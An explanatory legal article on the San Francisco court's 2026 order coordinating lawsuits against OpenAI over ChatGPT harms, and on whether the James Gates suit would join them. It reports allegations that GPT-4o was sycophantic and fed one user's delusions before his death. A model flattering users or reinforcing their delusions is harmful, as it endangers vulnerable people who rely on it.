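The request came from plaintiffs in seven lawsuits that Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center had filed in November 2025. Their lawyers included Meetali Jain, who now represents James Gates. The plaintiffs wanted to group their cases with *Raine*, the suit over a California teenager's suicide. They argued that all eight cases involved the same defendants and the same product, "and even version", and that OpenAI would probably raise the same defenses in each.

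Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026. The first page of San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists only five lawsuits, but the order covers 12:

- Five began in Los Angeles: *Fox*, *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Gray*.
- Five began in San Francisco: *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin*, *Raine* and *First County Bank*.
- *DeCruise* began in San Diego and *Jacquez* in Alameda County.

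Most of these lawsuits concern harm to the person who used ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, for example, describes a man who allegedly developed delusions after the release of GPT-4o and later died. *First County Bank* is the most relevant exception because the bank is the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate.

OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and the Adams estate opposed it. The order does not include their reasons, but they may have feared delay, since the Raines had sued more than two months before the seven petitioners and Murphy suspended every case until a coordination judge took over. During that pause, no party could challenge a complaint or ask the court to force the other side to produce evidence. OpenAI had already asked for a stay, and Murphy took that request off the calendar because his order made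 it unnecessary.

Murphy also left out a thirteenth lawsuit, *Knowlton*, because he had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice. He said the lawyers could raise it with the coordination judge, so new cases can be added later, but not automatically.

There is no report that the Gates suit has joined the coordinated cases, but it probably will. Tech Justice Law expects its October cases to be added, according to Bernard and Hendrix, and many of the dozen suits it had already brought against OpenAI in California are in the group. If a party objects, the coordination judge will have to decide whether the common questions outweigh the differences between the cases.

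Like the petitioners, James Gates blames GPT-4o, sycophancy and OpenAI's haste, and he must show that the law treats ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI's best argument for keeping him out would be that he was not a user and did not become dependent on the chatbot. But Murphy included the Adams estate, whose case involves a non-user and an attack by a relative, even though the estate objected. OpenAI supported the whole arrangement, so it would be difficult for the company to argue now that the Gates case does not belong.

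Joining would give James Gates several advantages. OpenAI would have to produce its general records about GPT-4o only once, and he could use documents that other plaintiffs' lawyers had already obtained. A single order could require the company to preserve the old model for everyone's experts. His own lawyers are already involved, so he would have some influence over the strategy.

The main disadvantage of coordination is that Gates could wait years for his own trial. Ten months after Murphy's order, the families in the group were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The coordination judge's schedule would probably replace OpenAI's deadline for answering the Gates complaint. Judges in large proceedings also tend to choose a few cases for early trials, and a suicide or the killing of Suzanne Adams might seem more representative than an alleged poisoning with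 no medical record.

He would also share some of the group's risk. If the coordination judge decided that ChatGPT is not a product, the ruling would almost certainly apply to him. An appeal would go to the First Appellate District, the court of appeal for the San Francisco area, and its published decision would normally bind trial judges throughout California. He would face the risk of an unfavorable appellate decision even outside the group, but inside it his lawyers could help argue the point before the coordination judge ruled.

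The other plaintiffs' documents might show what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o, but coordination would not help him prove the facts particular to his case, such as what was in his drink and who put it there. If the judge applied North Carolina law to his claims, he could also lose the benefit of any victory the Californian plaintiffs won on strict product liability.
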